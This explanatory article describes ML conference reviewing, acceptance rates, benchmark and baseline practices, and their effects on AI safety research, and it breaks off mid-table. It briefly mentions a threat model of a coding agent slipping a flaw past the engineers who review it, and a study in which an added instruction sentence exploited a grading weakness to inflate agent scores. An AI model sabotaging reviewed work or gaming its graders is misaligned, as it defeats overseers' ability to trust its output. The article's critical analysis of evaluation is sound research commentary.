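# How benchmark competition and peer review in machine learning shape AI safety research

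## How machine learning papers are judged and what counts as safety research

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn tasks from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, where volunteer reviewers, most of them authors themselves, assess the papers. Many papers compete on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a metric, a rule for turning a system's answers into a number, so that anyone can compare systems. AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has developed partly inside this publishing system and partly outside it. Safety researchers who want academic careers usually have to satisfy the same reviewers as researchers working on faster image recognition.

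Three general conferences dominate machine learning: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

### Why conferences matter more than journals

Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but AI researchers favor conferences. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) attributes this to the pace of the research, and rates the impact of conference papers as comparable to that of many prestigious journals. A conference has one deadline and one decision date a few months later, whereas a journal can request revisions indefinitely. Machine learning has respected journals, but they also rely on conferences for an audience. To give journal papers more visibility, NeurIPS (2026) included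 88 that three journals had already accepted in its December meeting, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

This affects doctoral students most. Papers at these conferences help them get internships, research jobs and faculty posts. The people hiring often work on something else and cannot easily judge the research directly, so they rely partly on the venue's name. A rejection sets the student back months, while a reviewer who wrote a careless review faces no consequences, an imbalance that Kim and colleagues want to correct. They also describe a cycle in which grants depend on frequent papers at top venues, which further increases submissions. They say that some authors submit unfinished work just to collect the reviews, but give no figure for how common this is. Their paper is a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report a new method or result.

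The growth itself is easy to document. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, written for the cloud-computing company Nebius, recall that about 600 scientists came to the first NeurIPS, in Denver in 1987, and that its proceedings held 90 papers. For 2026 they give about 35,000 attendees, spread over Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, and 7,896 papers in the main track, the principal route to a fully reviewed paper in the proceedings. Official totals from ICLR (2026), ICML (2026) and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) allow a comparison of acceptance rates:

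| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

If NeurIPS accepted the same share of submissions in 2026 as in 2025, its 7,896 accepted papers came from roughly 32,000 submissions. There is a second pair of figures for ICML. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* gives 23,918 submissions, and Sokolov and Kogan counted 6,352 accepted papers. Both pairs give an acceptance rate of 26.6%, though they probably differ in which kinds of paper they include.

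ICLR's acceptance rate also needs explaining. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the submissions, in many cases presumably after seeing the reviews. ICLR accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers that remained until a decision. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. Area chairs, who are senior reviewers, weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. ICLR (2026) had 1,634 area chairs, about one for every twelve submissions. It had doubled their number in a year, while submissions rose from 11,603 to 19,525.

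### From preprint to decision

Suppose a doctoral student has found a new way of training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and wants to publish it at NeurIPS 2026. The student will probably first post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has yet checked, on a site such as arXiv. NeurIPS (2026) permits this in its main-track handbook and only asks reviewers not to search for preprints of the papers they judge. Specialists may therefore have read and cited the work long before any decision, and the conference mostly adds its approval.

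The student submits the paper through OpenReview, a website that several conferences use to run reviewing and publish reviews. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September for decisions. The student gets nine pages for the main text, leaves out all names, and may not send the paper to another archival venue (one that counts as formal publication) while NeurIPS is reviewing it. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read, and the conference assigns papers partly based on those bids. A paper usually gets three or four reviews; ICLR averaged 3.9 per valid submission.

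Reviewers write a summary, a discussion of strengths and weaknesses, and questions for the authors, and they also give scores. At NeurIPS, the scores run from 1 to 4 for each of quality, clarity, significance and originality, from 1 to 6 for the paper overall, and from 1 to 5 for the reviewer's confidence. Under the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, quality means sound work with well-supported claims, and clarity means that an expert could reproduce the results from the text. For significance, reviewers consider whether others will use or build on the work, and whether it handles a difficult task better than earlier work. A fresh insight into existing methods is enough for originality, even without a new method.

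The wording of the overall scale emphasizes experiments. A 5, the ordinary "accept", requires "good-to-excellent evaluation" as well as technical solidity and likely impact. The descriptions of the two borderline grades, 3 and 4, give "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject. Evaluation here means the tests that support a paper's claims, which for a paper like the student's are mostly benchmark results.

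Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first meta-review, a short verdict on the reviews. If the reservations seem too serious for a reply to resolve, the area chair says so and suggests submitting a revised paper elsewhere. For a borderline paper, the area chair lists the questions that will decide the outcome, such as whether a central proof contains an error. Only a few authors learn at this stage that their paper is likely to be accepted. The authors then have up to 10,000 characters to answer each review, and may report new results but may not upload a new version of the paper. Authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the answers, and then the reviewers and area chair continue the discussion among themselves. Reviewers can change their scores during these discussions.

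After the reviewers, the area chair considers the paper and goes through the decision with a senior area chair. Neither has to follow the reviewers' scores. ICLR expects its area chairs to weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment. NeurIPS allows area chairs to overrule even a unanimous panel, though they rarely do.

A leak at ICLR 2026 tested the role of area chairs. Midway through the discussion period, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR restored all scores to what they were before the authors' replies, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how each discussion would have ended. Acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and ICLR took this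 as a sign that its response had worked. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that area chairs stay close to the scores whoever they are.

The share of papers an area chair recommends for acceptance can be far from the conference average. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao reports handling 16 papers and recommending one for acceptance, compared with about four at ICML's overall rate.

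If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the student gets one more page for the final version, an author presents it in person, and the reviews become public. If NeurIPS rejects it, the student will probably submit it to ICML 2027. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives a deadline of 22 January and an opening day of 31 July. The paper would then be presented at a conference almost fifteen months after it was first submitted. That is a long time in a doctorate, but trying again makes sense because different reviewers may well decide differently.

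### Reading a results table

The student's paper will almost certainly contain a table like the following one, in which the systems and all the numbers are fictitious.

| System | Dangerous requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without extra training | 61.0 | 97.5 |
| Keyword filter | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| Method A, from last year | 88.4 | 94.1 |
| New method | 91.3 | 93.8 |
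| New method without its second stage | 86.9 | 94.0 |

Each column is a benchmark. The first has 1,000 dangerous requests and measures the percentage that a system refuses. The second has 1,000 harmless requests that sound alarming and measures the percentage that a system answers, to catch systems that refuse everything.

The top three rows are baselines, which are existing methods that the paper compares with its own. The choice of baselines matters because almost any method looks strong compared with a keyword filter. NeurIPS counts a missing critical baseline among the core problems that an area chair may ask authors to fix.

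State of the art (SOTA) means the best score reported so far on a given benchmark. On dangerous requests, the previous best was Method A's 88.4, and the new method scores 91.3, a gain of 2.9 points, or 29 more requests out of 1,000. On harmless requests, the chatbot without further training has the best score in the table, and the new method does slightly worse than Method A. A claim of "state-of-the-art results" in the abstract would therefore be true only for dangerous requests. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark, and the new method would go to the top of one for dangerous requests.

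The last row is an ablation, in which the authors remove one part of their method and measure again to see whether that part affects the score. Removing the second stage lowers the score by 4.4 points, to below Method A, so that stage accounts for the entire lead. Reviewers often ask for more ablations, and NeurIPS uses one as its example of an extra experiment a reviewer might suggest.

A reader can take in such a table in half a minute, but it does not show whether the 1,000 requests resemble what a determined attacker would type, or why the second stage helps. NeurIPS is aware that scores can draw attention away from other merits. It reminds area chairs that new approaches cannot be expected to match the state of the art at first, and that some papers need no large experiments.

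### What safety research covers

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. Its core is work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. It also covers resistance to attack and misuse, tests for dangerous abilities, ways of supervising systems that might misbehave, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Some researchers include fairness and privacy, while others reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks. Any count of safety papers therefore depends heavily on the definition used. Papers are also hard to classify because the same work can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, is alignment research that also makes a better product.

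Reviewers tick the "safety and security" box on the NeurIPS review form when a submission raises an ethical concern of that kind, whatever its topic, so the box is a poor guide to which papers count as safety research.

Safety researchers contribute to the field in several forms:

- A method is a procedure that makes a system safer or easier to check, like the student's training scheme.
- A benchmark, as a contribution, is the test itself: somebody had to write the 1,000 dangerous requests and decide what counts as a refusal.
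- A case study examines one behaviour closely, often in a single model, for instance how one chatbot came to flatter its users.
- A threat model is an explicit account of what could go wrong, through whom or what, and under which conditions. One might set out how a coding agent could slip a flaw past the engineers who check its work.
- A conceptual argument clarifies or disputes an idea by reasoning, for example that a chatbot can refuse every dangerous request on a list and still be unsafe.
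- A negative result is evidence that something people expected to work, or to be true, does not or is not.
- A replication repeats a published experiment to find out whether the result holds.

Some of these forms fit the conferences' categories better than others. For 2026, NeurIPS asked main-track authors to label each paper as General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility or Negative Results (NeurIPS, 2026). A new method normally goes under General, while a benchmark goes to a separate evaluations and datasets track. Conceptual arguments can go to the position paper track. Replication gained an official place only in 2026, when NeurIPS turned the reproducibility challenge that Joelle Pineau had started at ICLR in 2018 into a track (NeurIPS, 2026).

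Negative results have a label, but papers under it must meet a higher standard of significance and originality. The finding has to contradict a widely held belief and be supported by analysis, so a failed experiment alone is not enough. NeurIPS's example is a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who argued that the explanations of why older kinds of model cope with unfamiliar data cannot account for the success of neural networks. The Concept & Feasibility label, for ideas too large to validate in one paper, carries the same higher standard. Case studies and threat models have no label. Researchers can submit them under General, where reviewers apply the ordinary criteria, or rewrite a threat model as a position paper.

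## What machine learning venues reward, according to their critics

The NeurIPS guidelines allow for papers that report no new best score, but several critics within machine learning doubt that reviewers apply this much in practice. They think a paper's chances depend mainly on its scores and on how novel its technique looks, and that authors write accordingly. Some of these critics base their view on counts, while others rely on examples or their own experience as authors and reviewers.

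### Four troubling trends

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, written for an ICML workshop of debates, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) described four patterns that they believed were spreading. They drew many of their examples from their own work or that of established researchers, because junior researchers could not easily have responded.

The first pattern is speculation presented as explanation. The inventors of batch normalization, a popular technique for making neural networks easier to train, attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly the changes in the signals inside a network during training. They never specified how to measure this shift, and later work suggested that the explanation was wrong, but other researchers repeated it as a well-known fact. Steinhardt admits to doing something similar in a paper on attacks against learning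 systems. He and his co-authors wrote that data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room, but they ran no experiment to check.

Authors also fail to identify where their gains come from. They change several things at once, report the total improvement and leave out the ablations that would show which change mattered. Suppose one team tests three ideas and reports that only the simplest raises the score. A rival team combines all three, skips the ablations and gets the same score. The rival's paper looks more inventive, but readers learn less from it. Lipton and Steinhardt think that reviewers encourage this by emphasizing technical novelty, and they suggest that reviewers ask themselves whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job.

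Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the term "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer to describe mixing formal and informal claims so that readers cannot tell what the mathematics supports. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague who was realistic about what convinces reviewers advised him to add equations to a paper. Steinhardt admits he included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm he was presenting. A better-known case is the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training procedure. It included a theorem about a simpler class of problems than training neural networks, and the proof later turned out to be wrong, although Adam worked well in practice.

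Their last complaint is about language. A name like "reading comprehension" makes a system that predicts answers on one dataset sound more capable than it is. Researchers also stretch established terms, as Lipton did with "generative model", and use "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that combine several meanings. One of the critics' examples is "interpretability", now a large branch of safety research. Another comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding book of the safety literature, which relates intelligence to optimization power in an equation as if each were a single number.

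Lipton and Steinhardt only speculate about the causes. Strong results may lead authors and reviewers to excuse weak arguments. Conferences review each paper in a single round, so a reviewer may accept a paper with impressive numbers and a poor explanation because the authors might not fix the explanation even after a rejection. Rapid growth had also reduced the share of experienced reviewers. Newcomers may ask for new architectures or be impressed by irrelevant theorems, and overworked veterans may fall back on checklists. Outside the conferences, journalists favor systems that sound human, and investors have sometimes funded a startup because of one paper.

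Lipton and Steinhardt did not sample papers systematically or count how often the patterns occurred. Their examples show that the patterns appeared in prominent papers, but they present the spread of these patterns only as an impression. They add that reproducibility had improved greatly over the previous decade and that a paper with one of these faults can still be good. They also report objections from people who read their drafts, who suggested that a faster, messier literature might make more progress overall, and that strict standards might keep out unusual ideas or, as in economics, stretch the publication of one paper over years. They reply that most of the remedies require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They also wanted conferences to publish criticism, which is similar to the refutations track that other researchers later proposed.

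### When the baseline gets the same tuning

Lipton and Steinhardt could point to a careful experiment as evidence that papers report gains without identifying their source. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs for networks that predict the next word of a text. The oldest was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), from 1997. The others were the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated search.

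How well such a network performs depends on its design and its hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much each error changes the network. Melis and colleagues used a program to search for the best settings for each of the three designs, then tested the tuned networks on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a network's predictions of the next word are. A perplexity of 60 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

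| Design | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |
| Design from automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |

All the networks in the table have 24 to 28 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After equal tuning, the LSTM beats the new designs by 3.9 and 1.4 points. In the published scores it had trailed them by 3.6 and 5.0 points, from which a researcher would reasonably have concluded that the new designs were better. Chance does not explain the reversal, because retraining the same network from a different random start changed the result by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable.

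These results still don't show that the LSTM is the best design. The LSTM in the table has four layers. With one layer it scored 59.5, almost the same as the 59.7 of the automatically found design, which also had one layer. Some of the improvement came from extra components that Melis and colleagues added, and on a third dataset, where the task was to predict single characters, their networks did not beat the published record. They concluded that the three designs have similar capacity and that the apparent differences came mostly from how well researchers had trained them.

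This can happen without anyone cheating. The inventors of a method adjust it for months while developing it, which Melis and colleagues consider almost unavoidable, while a baseline often gets whatever settings its own authors published. The student's new way of training a chatbot might lose its whole lead over Method A if Method A were tuned as carefully. Reviewers would have trouble noticing, because a results table does not show how much each method was tuned. Checking also takes a lot of computation, since the program needed about 1,500 trial runs to find good settings for one network.

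### Evaluation failures and stated values

Weak baselines appear in many parts of machine learning. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on how researchers evaluate their systems. They sorted what they found into problems of internal validity (whether a comparison on one benchmark is sound) and external validity (whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other tasks).

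Many problems of internal validity resemble the LSTM's. In information retrieval, for example, a method from 2004 outperformed every neural approach that researchers developed through 2019. Measurement details can matter just as much. Changing the settings of BLEU, a metric for scoring machine translation systems, can move a score by up to 1.8 points, and on one leaderboard the top two systems were 0.14 points apart.

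Even when a benchmark compares systems fairly, its results may not hold in practice. Researchers trained a system to recognize collapsed lungs on X-rays, and it scored well partly by spotting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. It did much worse on patients who had not yet been treated, the ones for whom a diagnosis would have been useful.

The review shows that the same failures recur in subfields that have little contact with each other, but it cannot establish how common they are, because researchers tend to re-examine results they already suspect. Liao and colleagues themselves examined a random sample of 103 benchmarking papers from four large conferences and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer. They do not say how many datasets would be enough, since that depends on the problem.

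Critics in language technology call one product of this system SOTA-chasing, meaning research aimed at a new best score that adds little understanding. They object partly because linguists and dictionary makers stop coming to conferences where a popular dataset and a winning number are the surest way to get a paper accepted, and because students choose topics that will get them through the next round of reviews. They partly blame conferences that send papers to reviewers outside their specialty, who can follow a winning number more easily than an unfamiliar argument. Shared tests do not have to work this way. The Text Retrieval Conference, closely associated with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has run common evaluations of search systems for decades, and its participants promise not to advertise their results. Whether a paper is SOTA-chasing is a matter of judgement,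 however. Counting such papers, unlike counting new best scores, requires agreement on what understanding is.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what researchers praise in their own work. They read the main explanatory parts of 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and marked, sentence by sentence, each property presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only two papers mentioned possible harms, and only one of those discussed them.

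Just as important for safety researchers, Birhane and colleagues found that the novelty authors claimed was nearly always a new method or theoretical result. Very few authors offered a philosophical argument or a synthesis as their contribution, and few openly criticized earlier datasets or goals.

Coding the papers required judgement. Pairs of annotators independently read 40% of them, and their agreement on which values a paper expressed was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the categories of harm was 0.79. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only papers that reviewers accepted and others then cited heavily, so it cannot show what reviewers prefer without rejected papers for comparison. Birhane and colleagues reason that authors write to win over reviewers, so a paper's text reveals what its authors expect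 reviewers to value. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The figure for harms is also dated, because NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement of broader impact in 2020, after the newest papers in the sample.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts nearly all of the critics' complaints but still defends benchmarks. In an essay on the institute's website, Hardt lists the complaints that fixed tests narrow research, competition encourages gaming, models exploit quirks in the data, and results do not carry over to the real world, and then writes, "All of this is true." Hardt also agrees with the critics about what the field rewards, calling benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that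 under this rule, a new method's justification depends largely on whether it beats the state of the art.

Defenders of benchmark competition point out that AI has made real progress, mainly by climbing leaderboards. For nearly a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and image recognition kept improving. Statistical theory gave little reason to expect this. A test set is supposed to be kept private, because people who test against it repeatedly will end up fitting their models to its quirks, but machine learning researchers put theirs online. Even so, when others checked popular benchmarks and more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, they found little or no such overfitting, as Liao and colleagues also report.

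Hardt's best evidence is that the ranking of models usually carries over from one dataset to a similar one, even though their accuracy often doesn't. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

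This evidence answers only some of the criticism. The Penn Treebank leaderboard correctly ranked the newer networks above the LSTMs of the time, but researchers wrongly credited the networks' design for the better scores, and a stable ranking does not prevent that error. Rankings on one dataset also do not always hold on another. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which models with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not likely to do better on chest X-rays.

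It is harder to settle whether competition caused the progress, and Hardt concedes that the success of benchmarks is more a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson. Lipton and Steinhardt had anticipated the argument from success, and replied that much of the current culture was a result of machine learning's success rather than its cause, and that many of the papers behind deep learning were careful studies of how to train networks. They also concede that the breakthrough network on ImageNet combined several techniques, some of them unnecessary, without ablations, and that waiting for the ablations might not have been worth it. They recall a complaint from 1988 that AI researchers rarely published any evaluation of performance at all, a problem that benchmarks did at least end.

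Hardt does not expect benchmark rankings to remain as stable as they were without intervention. Language models train on much of the internet, so one model may outrank another because its training data included more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Models are also becoming better than the people who would grade them, and models used as judges favour their own outputs.

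### The complaints in 2025 and 2026

The complaint about baselines has held up best. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the usual one for language models is AdamW. Inventors of rival optimizers have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as several rivals had claimed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Another team's careful comparison ranked the rivals differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to how much text the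 models processed at each step.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) examined papers on graph learning, which deals with networks such as molecules or social ties. It found that 67.1% of the papers analysed gave at least one method a score significantly below one that another paper had already reported for it. A paper counts even if it has only one such entry in a large table. The share of individual results with this problem is lower, at most 29.6% on any dataset.

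The problem also appears in newer topics. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examines research on AI systems that improve themselves, a central concern in AI safety. In 26 studies, researchers claimed to have found a better process of improvement, and the new process won in 22 of the 23 studies with a relevant comparison. Only four compared an earlier and a later process from the same starting point and with the same budget.

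*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar finding about methods that automatically rewrite AI agents' instructions to raise their scores. The rewritten instructions were long, and the reported gains were sometimes large. A single sentence added to the original instructions reproduced the largest gains by exploiting a weakness in how the benchmark graded answers. When the researchers repaired the grading, the gains disappeared.

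Claims of state-of-the-art results are also often weaker than they sound. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task out of five and loses by 1 point on each of the others. A leads by 1.2 points on average, so its developers can claim the best score. Yet B is better at four of the five tasks, and dropping one task reverses the ranking. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked for such cases among the top models on ten public leaderboards, comparing them in pairs. A convincing winner had to pass three tests:

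- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead is more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- Its lead survives the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests. The thresholds are a matter of choice, but when Oh relaxed them one at a time on a well-known benchmark of 57 academic subjects, the failure rate stayed above 30%. The rate was highest among the top ten models, where developers are most likely to claim a record. Oh also found that between 2021 and 2025, the share of abstracts at major conferences that mentioned the state of the art often exceeded 30%, though not every mention is a claim to have beaten it.

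Speculation and mathiness are harder to count, and critics still rely mostly on examples. Sensational wording, such as words that stress novelty or importance, has been measured. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that it rose in NeurIPS abstracts from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, faster than in preprints from other fields. This count would miss the suggestive names and stretched terms that Lipton and Steinhardt described, such as "reading comprehension". *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that hype is increasing across 23 fields of study, possibly faster since AI writing tools arrived in late 2022, so machine learning's reviewers can hardly be the only cause.

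## Why overloaded reviewers fall back on benchmark scores

NeurIPS tells its reviewers that a paper need not set a new best score, yet authors keep reporting rejections for failing to set one. The usual explanation is that reviewers have many papers, little time and no reward for careful reviewing. They turn to proxy assessment, which means judging a paper by easily spotted signs of merit, such as a record score or an impressive-looking algorithm, instead of checking its claims. Authors then learn to supply those signs.

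### Why a busy reviewer looks at the score

Raffel (2026), in *Throwback Thursday*, describes a cycle that begins when admissions committees, employers and department rankings use acceptances at top venues as a measure of quality. Researchers therefore want as many acceptances as possible, but they know that decisions are partly luck. Outstanding papers are rare and take a long time, so the best strategy is to write many decent ones and resubmit each until it gets in. The extra submissions leave reviewers with more papers than they can read properly. Reviewers are also unpaid and suspect that the outcome is close to chance anyway, so they skim, ask whether the paper reaches the state of the art or whether the algorithm looks fancy enough, and write a short review. This makes decisions more random, which gives researchers even more reason to resubmit.

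Raffel wrote this in 2021, after a round of rejections, and it is one researcher's account. Parts of it are easy to confirm. Careless reviewers face few consequences, as Kim and colleagues complained, and many authors would rather not review at all. The main language-technology conferences share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, named after the Association for Computational Linguistics. In April 2024 it began requiring at least one author of each submission to volunteer as a reviewer. According to its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, some big labs then put forward the same senior author for all of their many submissions. Since May 2025, reviewers who disappear or write extremely terse reviews can lose the right to submit in the next cycle, and the best reviewers may win a free virtual registration.

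The overload is harder to see in the number of papers per reviewer, which has apparently not risen sharply at any one conference. Most NeurIPS reviewers had four papers each in 2014, and the load at ICLR 2026 was about the same, though these are different conferences and many people review for several a year. Conferences have kept the load down by recruiting many more reviewers, who are probably less experienced on average. Even specialists may be reading about unfamiliar methods, because the subject changes quickly. Kim and colleagues found that on average 17% of the top 20 keywords at a major AI conference change each year.

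There is some evidence that hurried reviewers are, if anything, slightly more generous. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared reviews for NeurIPS 2014 that arrived on time with late ones. The late reviewers wrote shorter reviews and were slightly less confident, but they gave higher scores for quality.

Benchmark scores are useful to reviewers who are short of time or unsure of the topic, because a results table is quick to read, while following a proof or an unfamiliar argument can take hours. A judgment based on scores is also easy to defend in the discussion afterwards, since other reviewers can see which method scored higher.

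The demand for record scores also encourages bad habits in authors. One is tuning baselines poorly, which Melis and colleagues measured. Beckham complains in *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop* that authors also choose settings by looking at the test data, which makes the final score too optimistic. Many also give no estimate of uncertainty, so 95.09% counts as beating 95.01%, although another run might reverse the order.

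In *Comment 265*, an anonymous contributor to an ACL panel advised authors who want an acceptance to use the latest neural models and propose state-of-the-art results. The contributor warned that if authors analyse their system's errors, reviewers will say the results weren't very good after all.

Comments like this come from people whose papers were rejected, who may have reason to exaggerate. The organizers of the 2021 ACL conference had less reason to, and their *Reviewing Advice* also states that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that failed to reach the state of the art. The wording leaves unclear how many reviewers did this.

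### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

Resubmitting only pays if a second set of reviewers may decide differently. NeurIPS has tested this twice.

In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Four papers dropped out. For the other 166, the committees decided as follows:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
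|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% on average. The overall disagreement rate was lower because most submissions end in rejection, and agreeing on those is relatively easy.

Many accounts of the experiment give 57% as the share of each committee's choices that the other rejected, a figure from a blog post published that same month. *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014), which uses the conference's abbreviation at the time, calculated it from the 43 disagreements by assuming that each committee had accepted 22.5% of its papers, or 37 to 38. If both had picked at random, the share would have been 77.5%. The committees actually accepted 43 and 44 papers, which lowers the share to 49.5% and the figure for random choice to about 75%.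 The 57% and 49.5% estimates are both imprecise because each rests on about 40 accepted papers. Price gave a range of 40% to 75%.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence broke each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + generosity of the reviewer + this reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

The model splits a review score into the quality that all of a paper's reviewers agree on, the reviewer's generosity (a tendency to score everything high or low), and the reviewer's personal opinion. Fitting it to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for generosity and 1.27 for personal opinion. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, personal opinion accounted for 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the remaining variation. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on just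 over 60% of the papers they accepted. Adding reviewers increased agreement, but each extra reviewer helped less than the one before.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations seven years later. The correlation was not significant among accepted papers (0.05) and weak among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The correlation may be lower among accepted papers partly because their scores are all fairly high and so vary less. Citations are also an imperfect measure of merit.

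By 2021 NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers believed its decisions had become more arbitrary. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2023) repeated the 2014 experiment and found almost the same result.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
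| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

This contradicts one step of Raffel's cycle, at least for those years, because submissions multiplied and decisions did not become more random. No later NeurIPS has repeated the experiment on this scale, but *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates disagreement without reviewing papers twice, by simulating pairs of committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers on each committee, its simulation for 2021 matches the 23.0% disagreement that NeurIPS measured that year.

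Carelessness cannot explain all of the disagreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of answers, the area chairs said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other's. Co-authors asked to rank papers they had written together also disagreed with each other about a third of the time. The two-committee experiment may overstate the disagreement slightly, because some authors replied only to the reviewers who had given their paper the higher scores.

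Even so, this much randomness in reviewing makes resubmission a sensible strategy. Price suggested a rough model in which committees reliably reject the worse half of submissions and toss a coin for the rest. A paper in the better half would then have a 7 in 8 chance of acceptance within three attempts.

Neither experiment can show whether reviewers rely on benchmark scores. If every reviewer rejected every paper without a record score, two committees would agree almost perfectly. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point about a committee that accepts papers by counting their references. Making random decisions and judging papers by proxies are separate problems, and a conference could reduce one by making the other worse.

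Reviewers filling in the 2014 review form had to say, under significance, whether the paper advanced "the state of the art in a demonstrable way" and, under quality, whether it was a complete piece of work "or merely a position paper". A reviewer who looked for a record score was therefore following instructions as well as saving time.

### Sixteen shortcuts and how often reviewers take them

Reviews themselves are better evidence of what reviewers look for. The guidelines of ACL Rolling Review list 16 common criticisms that reviewers should think twice about before calling them weaknesses. These six are the most relevant to benchmarks and to unusual kinds of paper:

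| Criticism | Reply in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| The results do not surpass the state of the art | A record is neither necessary nor sufficient for a contribution, and its absence matters only if the authors claim one |
| The authors could also do another experiment | This is a weakness only if the paper's claims depend on it |
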